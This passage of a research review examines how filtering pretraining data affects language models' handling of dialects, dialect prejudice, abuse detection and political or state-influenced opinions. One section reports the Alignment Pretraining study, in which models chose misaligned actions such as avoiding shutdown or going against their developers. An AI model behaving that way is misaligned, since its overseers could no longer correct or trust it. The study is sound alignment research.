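Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, from which Google's word blocklist had already removed many pages. They then trained three more on versions of C4 without the documents that the toxicity classifier Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The filter used only each document's text, not its source or author.

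| Share of C4's documents kept | Loss on the least toxic documents | Loss on the most toxic documents | Chance of a toxic continuation in 25 attempts, after a harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 44% |
| 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 28% |
| 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 20% |
| 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 17% |

Filtering made the models less toxic and, as expected, much worse at predicting toxic text. It also made them worse at predicting harmless text, but the effect differed between groups. On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the model trained on all of C4 had nearly the same loss for women (3.414) and men (3.412). Filtering raised the loss more for women. In a similar test on Americans of different ethnic backgrounds, the loss rose most for Hispanic Americans, although the unfiltered model had predicted text about them best.

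Filtering also raised the loss more on tweets in African American English than on white-aligned tweets. Even before filtering, the loss was 5.53 on the African American English tweets and 4.77 on the white-aligned ones, which means perplexity was about twice as high on the former.

This is good evidence that a document filter can cause uneven prediction error. It is less clear how much of the effect comes from losing particular text and how much from having less text overall. The strictest filter discarded 78% of the documents, and the model trained on the rest predicted C4 about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. A model trained on a random 22% of C4 would have separated the two explanations, but the comparison did not include one.

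Welbl and colleagues also warn that a small difference in loss can hide a large bias. They prove this for filters that screen a model's output. If such a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it can't raise the loss per token on a text of n tokens by more than:

−ln(ε) / n

Suppose a filter accepts only 1% of the texts that mention women, and each text has 100 tokens. The model's users would hardly ever see a text about women, but the loss on such texts would rise by at most 0.046 nats per token. Perplexity tests can therefore miss a serious failure in what a model writes.

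### From prediction error to worse answers

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers to judge what models wrote, to find out whether people notice the difference. They made GPT-2 less toxic in four ways, none of which removes anything from the pretraining corpus: training it further on harmless comments, steering its choice of words by two different methods, and having it write ten continuations and keeping the least toxic.

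The researchers first measured perplexity on harmless tweets. One steering method multiplied it by 2.1 for white-aligned English and by 4.3 for tweets that mentioned minority identities. The second method had adjustable strength. Without steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English, and at the second method's strongest tested setting it was almost 400 times as high. That ratio is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its likely size in a usable product.

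In the human test, the altered models and the original GPT-2 continued 100 half-finished tweets, 50 in African American English and 50 in white-aligned English, and three crowdworkers compared each altered model's continuation with GPT-2's. The altered models were less toxic but usually less fluent, and their continuations were worse when the prompt was in African American English. They often changed the subject. Crowdworkers preferred one method's continuations for staying on topic half as often after African American English prompts as after white-aligned ones.

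Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments used in all four methods, because harmless comments that use dialect or mention an identity group are too often labelled toxic. A toxicity classifier trained on such comments would make similar mistakes when filtering a corpus. But steering a model away from a dialect as it writes may do more harm than giving it fewer examples of that dialect in training, so these results don't show how much filtering the corpus would worsen the model's answers.

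Other studies compare finished models across language varieties. *Trans-EnV* (2025), which tests models on varieties of English, reports lower scores for Newfoundland, Welsh and Irish English than for Australian English and the English of southern England. The paper attributes this partly to the amount of text available. *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (2025) tested eight models adapted to French on idioms from Quebec. None was among the best performers, and four did worse than random guessing on at least one test. Most were trained on text written in France or machine-translated into standard French.

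These results fit the idea that missing text leads to poor understanding, but they don't show that a filter was responsible. Fewer people write in Welsh English than in Australian English, so an unfiltered corpus would also contain less of it.

Understanding a dialect is also different from writing it. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, describe a 2024 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overwhelmingly answered in standard American English, whichever of ten varieties of English the user wrote in. Some users may prefer this to an imitation of their dialect, but native speakers in the study also found the answers to less prestigious varieties more stereotyping and condescending.

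### Removing whole groups of sources

Welbl and colleagues filtered individual documents. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) also tested removing sources, as part of a project that trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters. They removed one group of sources at a time from the Pile, trained a model on the rest, fine-tuned it to answer questions, and tested it on 27 question sets.

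| Sources removed | Share of the corpus | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8% |
| Books | 7% | −2.7% |
| OpenWebText pages | 7% | −1.4% |
| PubMed (medical research) | 15% | −1.2% |
| Social sources | 1% | +0.4% |

Removing PubMed lowered scores on biomedical questions by 5.8%, so losing a source can damage a model's knowledge of that source's subject. But removing Common Crawl hurt performance on academic questions more than removing the academic sources did, probably because the web covers so many subjects.

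Removing the social sources seems harmless on these tests, which consist of questions about facts and reading passages and would hardly detect a poorer grasp of informal English. Longpre and colleagues don't give results by dialect, and the experiment with GitHub stars has no results by group either.

### Losing the ability to recognise abuse

Longpre and colleagues also filtered C4 by document, starting from a version made without the word blocklist. Removing 9% of the text with a quality classifier raised average question-answering scores by 2.5%, while removing 39% with a toxicity classifier lowered them by 2.7%. The smaller corpus may explain part of that loss, but removing the 8% of text with the lowest toxicity scores raised the average by 1.7%.

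They then fine-tuned the models to recognise offensive and hateful text. The more toxic text a filter had removed, the worse the model did. The model whose corpus had lost its least toxic documents did best on every test. Welbl and colleagues found a similar effect when they built a toxicity classifier from their most strictly filtered model. Its F1 score, which combines the share of toxic text caught with the share of flags that are correct, fell from 0.78 to 0.73.

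Toxicity filters could harm the people they are supposed to protect if a company uses a filtered model to moderate a forum and the model misses more of the abuse aimed at them. The Pile experiments show the same trade-off when a source is removed. Models trained without books produced 6.2% less toxic text but were 1.3% worse at recognising it.

### Whether scale or post-training closes the gap

Few newer experiments repeat Welbl and colleagues' comparison by dialect or identity. The nearest equivalent is a 2024 study, cited in *FineVision* (2025), of a model that learns from images and captions. Training only on images with English captions improved the model's results on benchmarks centred on Western countries, but made it worse at cultural understanding and for poorer groups. The filter selected captions by language, so the study is only indirect evidence about dialects of English.

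In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether large models need filtering at all. They made five filtered versions of 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl text, then trained models of several sizes on the raw text and on each filtered version, going through the text repeatedly. The smallest models did better with most of the filters than without filtering. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the raw text eventually gave the lowest loss, lower even than a version of DCLM's pipeline that kept only 2.1% of the tokens.

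The test text came from C4, FineWeb-Edu and a synthetic collection, so the raw text helped even with fairly polished English. If this holds at full scale, a developer with enough computing power could keep dialect text without making the model worse at standard English. But Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for a 240-trillion-token crawl, training on the raw text would overtake training on text filtered with RefinedWeb's filters at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly three million times what GPT-3's training needed. They also don't report results by dialect.

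In an image experiment, too, the benefit of filtering shrank with more training. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), filtering image-caption pairs by how well the caption matched the image cut the error rate on a standard recognition test from 34.7% to 31.2% after one billion training examples, but only from 24.3% to 23.9% after 30 billion.

Post-training doesn't reliably replace what pretraining missed. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the task before testing it, and the effects of filtering remained. They also found that a model pretrained on an old crawl did worse on newer text, even after fine-tuning on examples from the same year as that text.

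Post-training can also add bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research finding that reward models, which score a model's answers during post-training, were on average 4% less accurate on African American English and tended to steer conversations towards standard English. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) reports that training data become less culturally diverse between pretraining and post-training, partly because developers increasingly use post-training for mathematics and code.

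Developers can continue pretraining a model on text in the missing varieties. *DiaLLM* (2026) describes this approach, using 19.9 million tokens from 18 regional varieties of English. It also investigates a gap between how well a model copes with a variety and how well it writes it.

### Dialect prejudice

A model can understand a dialect and still judge its speakers harshly. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 models with tweets in African American English and in standard English, including 2,019 pairs with the same meaning. Each model completed sentences such as "A person who says [the tweet] tends to be", and the study compared the probabilities of different adjectives. The prompts never mentioned race.

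Hofmann and colleagues found that the models associated African American English with words such as "lazy", "dirty" and "stupid", and matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% and 22.8% of cases respectively. The models described African Americans much more favourably when asked about them explicitly.

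Larger models had lower perplexity on African American English but showed stronger hidden prejudice against its speakers. Training with human feedback improved what models openly said about African Americans but had no clear effect on the hidden prejudice.

Later tests have found similar patterns. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 rate dialect and standard English versions of the same tweets for 12 traits. All three favoured standard English, and the gap generally widened when they were given both versions together, as they might be when ranking job applicants. Fine-tuning Llama to give both versions the same score narrowed the gap for about half the traits and widened it for others. All three models date from 2024, so the results may not hold for the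 newest ones.

Abdullah and Orji tested ten openly available models on 260 sentences in four varieties of English, asking about the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate.

| Variety | Average perplexity | Association with negative adjectives, relative to standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 243 | +0.154 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 195 | +0.123 |
| Standard American English | 71 | 0 |
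| Nigerian Standard English | 46 | −0.167 |

The models were most negative about the varieties they found hardest to predict, with a correlation of 0.92. That correlation is based on only four points and could easily be chance (p is about 0.08), so it is weak evidence that missing text causes prejudice. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, which may have made them easier for other models to predict. The differences in the last column are only modestly larger than those produced by trivial changes, such as changing whether the speaker likes red or blue.

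Exclusion can't be the only cause of dialect prejudice, because unfamiliarity with a dialect wouldn't explain why models associate it with particular insults. Abdullah and Orji found that models associated Nigerian Pidgin especially with "foreign" and "corrupt", and African American English with "shady" and "unstable". These stereotypes presumably come from text that stayed in the corpus. Hofmann and colleagues point to "Mock Ebonics", parodies of African American English that are common online. Filters for slurs and open insults may miss these parodies.

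Unfamiliarity may still contribute. Kondapally and colleagues found some of their largest gaps for "articulation" and "incoherence", and a model that can't follow a sentence might well rate it as incoherent. For Nigerian Pidgin, models gave higher probabilities to both "loud" and "quiet", which looks more like confusion than a stereotype.

Filtering could also worsen models' dialect prejudice if it removes conversations between friends but misses parodies, because a larger share of the remaining dialect text would then be hostile. C4's word blocklist doesn't seem to have had this effect, since the readers in *Data Caricatures* found stereotypes more often in the version of C4 without the blocklist. A proper test would require training models with and without a filter and comparing their dialect prejudice, which none of these studies did.

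### Less abuse against poorer understanding

The main argument for toxicity filters is that minorities suffer most when a model learns to be abusive. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, estimate that 2.1% of pages in C4 and 4.1% in Common Crawl promote some kind of harm, although hate and violence account for only 0.2–0.3% of pages in each. They had six pretrained models continue 10,376 passages chosen to provoke harmful text, and 26.7% of the continuations were harmful. They haven't yet trained a model on filtered text, so their figures don't show how much filtering would help.

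Welbl and colleagues measured how much filtering reduced toxic output by using tweets as prompts and estimating the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. With the strictest filter, the chance fell from 72% to 22% for prompts in African American English, and from 59% to 14% for white-aligned prompts. Human ratings of toxicity fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for African American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for white-aligned English. With only 100 samples in each group, those ratings can't show which dialect benefited more. People who write in African American English probably did receive less abusive text, but the same filter made the model worse at predicting their language.

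A milder filter offers a better trade-off between reducing toxicity and limiting the increase in loss. In the first table of Welbl and colleagues' results, removing 15% of the documents produced about 60% of the strictest filter's reduction in toxicity after harmless prompts and less than a fifth of its increase in loss on the least toxic documents. The published figures don't show whether the harm to each group's text was equally small.

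Developers can also leave the corpus unfiltered and screen the model's output. In the same experiments, this reduced the chance of a toxic continuation after a harmless prompt from 44% to 5%, lower than any corpus filter achieved. The model keeps what it learned from the toxic text, including how to recognise abuse. But the screen also relies on a toxicity classifier, so it can suppress harmless answers that mention gay people or use a dialect. Developers can replace a faulty screen without retraining the model, which they would have to do to restore filtered text.

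## How excluding sources changes the opinions and values a model expresses

Excluding a source could have different effects on whether a model knows what a group believes, whether it can state the group's case in terms the group would accept, and whether it endorses that case when a user asks for an opinion. For example, if a developer blocks the websites of opponents of nuclear power, the model may still learn their conclusions from news reports, but learn their reasons mainly from their critics. It might then state their case badly but be no less likely to endorse it.

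Filtering training data can change a model's behaviour and its knowledge by very different amounts. Longpre and colleagues judged each document in the Pile separately and removed the most toxic 9%. Their combined measure of toxic output fell by 18%, while the model's ability to recognise toxic text fell by only 1%.

A model can also learn about a false claim without repeating it as true. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test in which the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked popular chatbots about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. The chatbots mostly debunked them. A chatbot can debunk a story only if the story or its rebuttal appeared in its training data or in a web search.

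Researchers have mostly measured how often a model agrees with a statement, because this is easy to count. They know much less about whether excluding sources makes a model worse at stating a view fairly.

### Training on partisan and state-controlled sources

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues continued pretraining two 2019 models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text. News sites and Reddit each supplied a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a centrist or non-political collection. The researchers chose the text by source, using ratings of news outlets and lists of partisan subreddits, and then removed hateful documents.

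The political compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements, gave each model a social and an economic score from −10 to 10. Training generally moved the models toward the political leaning of the text. The largest shift highlighted in the study was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03 after training on left-leaning subreddits. Most shifts were much smaller. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average and news text by 0.64, and training for longer or on more text didn't push the model to the extremes.

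The choice of sources also affected performance on practical tasks. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech. The version trained on left-leaning subreddits scored 89.8 on hate against Black people and 85.1 on hate against white people, compared with 88.0 and 86.9 for the version trained on right-leaning subreddits. In a similar test on misinformation, left- and right-leaning models were each stricter with outlets of the opposite leaning. Combining models with different leanings gave 90.9% accuracy on misinformation, compared with 88.6% for the best single partisan model. Text from the excluded side may therefore help a model detect errors that models trained on the other side's text miss.

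The political compass is a crude measure. Its statements are often vague and reflect Western debates, and RoBERTa could answer only by filling in the blank in "I ___ with this statement".

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a larger model, Llama 2 13B. They continued pretraining copies of the model, each on one of three collections: news articles scripted by the Chinese government, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random Chinese web pages. They then gave each version standard post-training in English and asked it 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system.

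After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave an answer more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two collections also made answers more favourable, but less so. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on random web pages answered yes. The model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

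Both experiments add sources to a model after pretraining. They show that a source can change what a model endorses, but they don't show how excluding that source from pretraining would have changed the model.

### When a source hardly mentions a subject

In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) compared two sources a developer might choose between. Chinese Wikipedia is blocked in mainland China. Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, is about 16 times larger, but it reviews every edit before publication and allows only government media as sources on sensitive political subjects.

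The researchers used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if they point the same way. A word's score is:

score = (average similarity to positive words) − (average similarity to negative words)

If "election" has an average similarity of 0.3 to words such as "stability" and 0.1 to words such as "chaos", it scores 0.2. Yang and Roberts subtracted the Wikipedia scores from the Baidu Baike scores and divided the difference by the scores' standard deviation. A negative number in the table means Baidu Baike's associations are less favourable than Wikipedia's.

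| Subject | Stability and prosperity versus chaos and decline | General praise versus criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Collective action, such as protests | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| The Chinese Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| People the party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

By convention, 0.5 is a medium difference and 0.8 a large one. Most of the results match the government's preferences, but the last row is inconsistent. By the second measure, Baidu Baike seems more favorable to dissidents than Wikipedia. Yang and Roberts suspect that Baidu Baike has too little text about dissidents to form clear associations. Of 18 dissidents, 12 had more pages linking to them on Wikipedia, even though it is much smaller. When the researchers tried to create an entry for the activist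 Wu'erkaixi, Baidu Baike returned an error.

Exclusion therefore seems to have affected factual recall about these people more than the opinions expressed about them. A test of favourability alone might miss this, because a model that has learned nothing about a dissident has no basis for criticising them.

An ordinary accuracy test could miss the differences too. Yang and Roberts trained programs on each set of embeddings to classify news headlines as positive or negative. The best program was right 82.8% of the time with Baidu Baike's embeddings and 81.6% with Wikipedia's, so a developer might reasonably prefer Baidu Baike. But the programs tended to rate headlines about freedom and protests more negatively with Baidu Baike's embeddings. When a headline said Taiwan's president hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy, one program classified it as negative with Baidu Baike's embeddings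 and positive with Wikipedia's.

The comparison shows what can happen when a developer replaces one reputable source with another, but it can't isolate the effect of censorship, because the two encyclopedias also differ in their editors and coverage. Word embeddings are also much simpler than current language models and don't answer questions.

### Excluding abuse can make a model harder to correct

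Developers usually exclude abusive forums to make their models less abusive. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether this still helps when developers also train or instruct the finished model to behave well. They pretrained models with about a billion parameters on the same amount of C4 text, plus posts from a notoriously abusive board on the forum 4chan in proportions from 0% to 25%.

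The table compares the model trained on C4 alone with one whose training data was 10% 4chan text. The scores measure the toxicity of each model's output, from 0 to 100, on prompts from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts.

| Correction | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, with 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts, with 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
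| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the other model before correction, but less toxic after each correction in the table.

Li and colleagues attribute this to how a model represents concepts. A concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in the model's internal activity, and steering pushes the activity away from that direction as the model writes. If a model has seen little toxic text, its direction for toxicity may overlap with those for unrelated concepts, so steering affects them too. In support of this explanation, simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of the model trained on 4chan text than from that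 of the model trained without it.

The benefit of including 4chan text is less clear under strong steering, because steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Strong steering raised the loss to 2.88 for the model trained on C4 alone and 3.23 for the one trained with 4chan text. It is fairer to compare the first model under strong steering with the second under medium steering, where its loss was 2.85. At those settings, the second model had a much lower ToxiGen score (8.2 compared with 19.8) but a slightly higher RealToxicityPrompts score (14.3 compared with 13.3). The steered models also became more toxic again when the share of 4chan text rose above about 10%.

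This experiment concerns a whole source, but the researchers again added it rather than excluding it. C4's word blocklist had already removed many pages, so the result suggests that excluding abusive text can go too far. It doesn't show that every forum a developer now blocks would be useful. The toxicity scores come from Perspective, which makes many mistakes on reclaimed slurs, and the main tests don't measure whether the models adopted the board's political views.

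### Tracing opinions to a corpus

Another way to study the effect of sources is to compare a trained model's opinions with those in its training text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) did this for three openly documented model families in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, which they have since revised with newer classifiers. They used two language models to classify sampled documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

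| Text | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3, pretraining text for Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3, used late in Olmo 3's pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3's example answers for post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3's preferred and rejected answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

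Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, most of all in the post-training data. The classifiers missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true left-to-right ratios may be higher. Ceron and colleagues also counted news articles by the leaning of their outlet, and articles from left-leaning outlets outnumbered those from right-leaning ones in the three pretraining collections for which they report this count.

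They then compared the training text with the models' answers on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. For each issue, the text's position is:

(supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

If 60 documents support a policy and 40 oppose it, the text's position on that policy is (60 − 40) / 100, or 0.2. To find a model's position, the researchers asked it about 239 statements from European voting guides, 2,160 times each in varied wording. The models' positions correlated with the text's at 0.88 on average.

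That correlation is strong, but it is based on only eight issues and can't establish which text caused the opinions. The four pretraining collections had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model's positions would probably match a collection it wasn't trained on almost as well as the one it was trained on.

The similarity between the collections suggests that differences in filtering have had little effect on the direction of a corpus's politics. Filtering may affect how strongly a corpus leans, since the less curated collections differed from Olmo 3's on foreign and economic policy. But all four collections had gone through some selection, so the study has no unfiltered corpus to compare them with.

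Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public corpus derived from Common Crawl, for documents that shared long passages with government-scripted articles or articles on an official study app. They found 3.1 million matching documents, which was 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.3% to 24%.

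Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. A blocklist covering all of those sites would miss the other 88%, about 2.7 million documents in which other sites had copied or quoted the text.

Commercial models seem to have learned from such text as well. They completed distinctive official phrases between 3% and 10% of the time when given the first half. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government in 75.3% of cases. In a test covering 37 countries, commercial models tended to give more favourable answers in the local language when the country had less press freedom. These comparisons between languages are correlational, so other differences between the languages' text could explain some of the gap.

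Organised groups can influence even a trusted source. *Small edits, large models* (2026) traces effects on model behaviour to an advocacy group's edits on Wikipedia. A rule that favours Wikipedia over ordinary websites therefore also gives more weight to whoever succeeds in changing its articles.

### Removing writing about AI

The clearest test of removing a body of writing from training data involves writing about AI, much of which describes systems that deceive their makers or resist being shut down. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on such writing makes a model more likely to behave that way.

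The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. For one model, they used a word blocklist to remove documents about AI and evil non-human characters such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The blocklist removed 9.3% of the text in the main stage of pretraining and 7.9% in a shorter final stage. The researchers replaced this text with repeated documents from the rest of the corpus, so the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same amount of text. Other models trained on the full corpus plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved either badly or well.

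The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions in thousands of invented situations. One action was misaligned, meaning it went against what the developers or users wanted, for example by avoiding shutdown. There were two sets of questions, and the synthetic documents covered situations only from the first.

| Change to the corpus | Misaligned choices, first set | Misaligned choices, second set |
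|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |
| Writing about AI removed, documents about well-behaved AI added | 4% | 4% |

Removing a body of writing changed what the model chose, but adding good examples had a much larger effect. On a personality test, the filtered model chose more answers associated with manipulation, narcissism and psychopathy than the unfiltered one. Its answers were closer to random guessing, and Tice and colleagues think it had a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave.

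All the models then received the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on added text about well-behaved AI. The model with the added text also did substantially better than the filtered one, so the strongest evidence that an effect survives post-training comes from adding text rather than filtering it out. The model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than the unfiltered one. This resembles the 4chan result, where unwanted text in pretraining made later correction more effective.

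The blocklist removed documents by subject, whatever their source, and presumably took out many harmless articles about computing. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, so some differences could be due to chance. The models also chose between two written options, which is much simpler than acting in the world. Writing about AI may be a special case too, because developers call the model an AI assistant. That label gives the model an obvious connection to such writing, but no similar connection to a newspaper's politics.

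A later study, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), suggests that the content of the added documents matters. The researchers trained models on documents about a charter of desired behaviour. For some of the charter's rules, they replaced examples of models following the rule with general descriptions of it, which weakened the benefit in both models tested. If the same is true of other subjects, removing a community's own conversations could do more damage than the amount of text removed suggests, even if articles describing the community remain.

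### Whether post-training decides

Excluding sources may matter little in a finished product, because post-training sets the values that users see. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed models through post-training and found that the first step, training on example answers, largely established the values they expressed. The next step, training on preferred and rejected answers, changed those values little with widely used data, because the two kinds of answer usually expressed similar values. This step could override the earlier values when synthetic data made the answers' values differ more.

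Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the opinions in post-training directly. They used survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers, and trained three pretrained models on 11 mixtures, from entirely Republican answers to entirely Democratic ones. They measured a model's leaning as:

agreement = Democratic matches / (Democratic matches + Republican matches)

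A model that matches the Democratic majority on 120 questions and the Republican majority on 60 scores 0.67. Versions of the same pretrained Llama model scored from 0.00 to 0.99 after training on different mixtures of example answers. A second round of training on a roughly balanced mixture brought every version back to about 0.5. Training on preferred answers was less effective than training on example answers at undoing an existing leaning.

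Post-training can reverse almost any political leaning on the questions it covers. The leaning shifted less on questions that the post-training hadn't covered. The models became more one-sided than their training mixtures, although asking them to reason before answering reduced this.

That difference may reconcile these results with those of Tice and colleagues. Their post-training data mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while their tests concerned deception and the pursuit of power. The effects of pretraining may have persisted because post-training hardly addressed those subjects. The hidden dialect prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues measured also persisted after training with human feedback.

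Testing a model before post-training can also understate what it has learned. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes adding text about a desired character from the start of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, a model trained this way scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the gap between the two models appeared only after post-training.

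Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3's political opinions leaned the same way before and after post-training, which suggests that pretraining contributes. But the post-training data also leaned that way, so their study can't measure how much each stage contributed. The evidence as a whole indicates that developers can use post-training to set a model's answers on familiar controversies, while pretraining has more influence on subjects that nobody thought to cover in post-training, including obscure local disputes and the beliefs of small communities.

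### Why removal isn't the reverse of addition

Except for the comparison of encyclopedias, the experiments on political and abusive sources all add text. Even if adding 6,400 articles makes a model more favourable to a government, there are several reasons to doubt that removing 6,400 would make it equally less favourable.

The first is that Feng and colleagues and Waight and colleagues both added their text after the rest of pretraining, when it may have an unusually strong effect. Tice and colleagues found that documents inserted towards the end of pretraining changed a model's choices more than similar documents spread throughout, at least before post-training. The same articles scattered through a normal corpus might have less effect.

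The effect of blocking a source also depends on how much of its text appears elsewhere. Official Chinese text appears on so many sites that blocking its publishers would leave most of it in the corpus. A small religious community may publish nearly everything on two websites, and blocking those would remove almost all of its own account of its beliefs. A source filter could therefore affect a minority much more than a well-funded propaganda campaign.

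The effect of excluding sources may not be proportional to the amount removed. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, changing one party's share of the training answers shifted the model's leaning on questions outside the training data mainly when that share was between 30% and 70%, and made little difference beyond that range. If pretraining works similarly, removing some of a dominant group's sources might change nothing, while removing the same amount from one side of an evenly divided debate could noticeably change the model's answers. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe a commercial model trained without state influence. A direct test would require pretraining two large models that differ only in whether their training data includes particular sources.

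### Which viewpoints a corpus should include

Some researchers think a corpus should represent a wide range of viewpoints, including unpopular ones. Yang and Roberts argue that nobody can define an unbiased attitude to democracy or surveillance, so the best available standard is that no idea is automatically excluded. They add that missing perspectives are hard to identify afterwards. Feng and colleagues also warn that filtering political text risks censorship and excluding people from political participation.

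*Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use safety methods, points out that a model can't produce information missing from its pretraining unless post-training or the user supplies it. A government that controls the filter could remove its critics' writing from the training data with the same tools that developers use against abuse. China's five percent rule already allows this, because content that harms the national image counts towards the limit.

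On the opposing view, developers may refuse to train models on abusive or deceptive sources. Ceron and colleagues reject equal representation as a goal because it could mean giving defenses of Nazism the same opportunity as other opinions. A source that lies about its facts or its identity also has a weaker claim to inclusion than one that openly argues for an unpopular view. Waight and colleagues are particularly concerned about messages whose origins are hidden. Newspaper readers can see who publishes the paper, but a chatbot may repeat a government's message as if it were neutral information.

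GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) proposes a regularly updated exclusion list of sites run by malicious state actors. GDI, which studies disinformation, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects with little mainstream coverage. Each repeated contested or false claims from sites aligned with the Russian government in about 70% of the 128 relevant answers. Both models were searching the web, so excluding the sites from pretraining wouldn't have solved the problem. The result differs from NPR's partly because chatbots can find few rebuttals on such subjects.

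The case for excluding a source is strongest when the source is deceptive and its text adds little that a model could not learn elsewhere. The case is much weaker when a developer treats low reputation as evidence of deception, because reliability ratings leave many small and foreign publishers unrated. Some sources are both deceptive and hard to replace. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a collection of 118 million state media articles, finds that state media supply up to 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. Excluding state media removes a large part of the available text in the language, but including it trains the model on a government's account of the people who speak Uyghur.

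## Ways to limit collateral exclusion

Developers can label doubtful text instead of removing it, give more weight to the text that remains after filtering, filter more narrowly, or let communities choose sources. Researchers have tried all four, but few measured the results by group. Most of the evidence concerns filters that judge individual sentences, documents or images. Only the work on web addresses and community selection deals with whole sources, and none of the evidence deals with authors.

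### Labels instead of removal

Conditional training keeps the text that a filter would discard, but marks it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, ran the toxicity classifier Detoxify over every sentence in 3.3 billion tokens of the Pile. They put one marker before the sentences with acceptable scores and another before the rest, then trained a small model on everything. They then prompted the model with the first marker, so that it imitated the sentences that had followed that marker in training.

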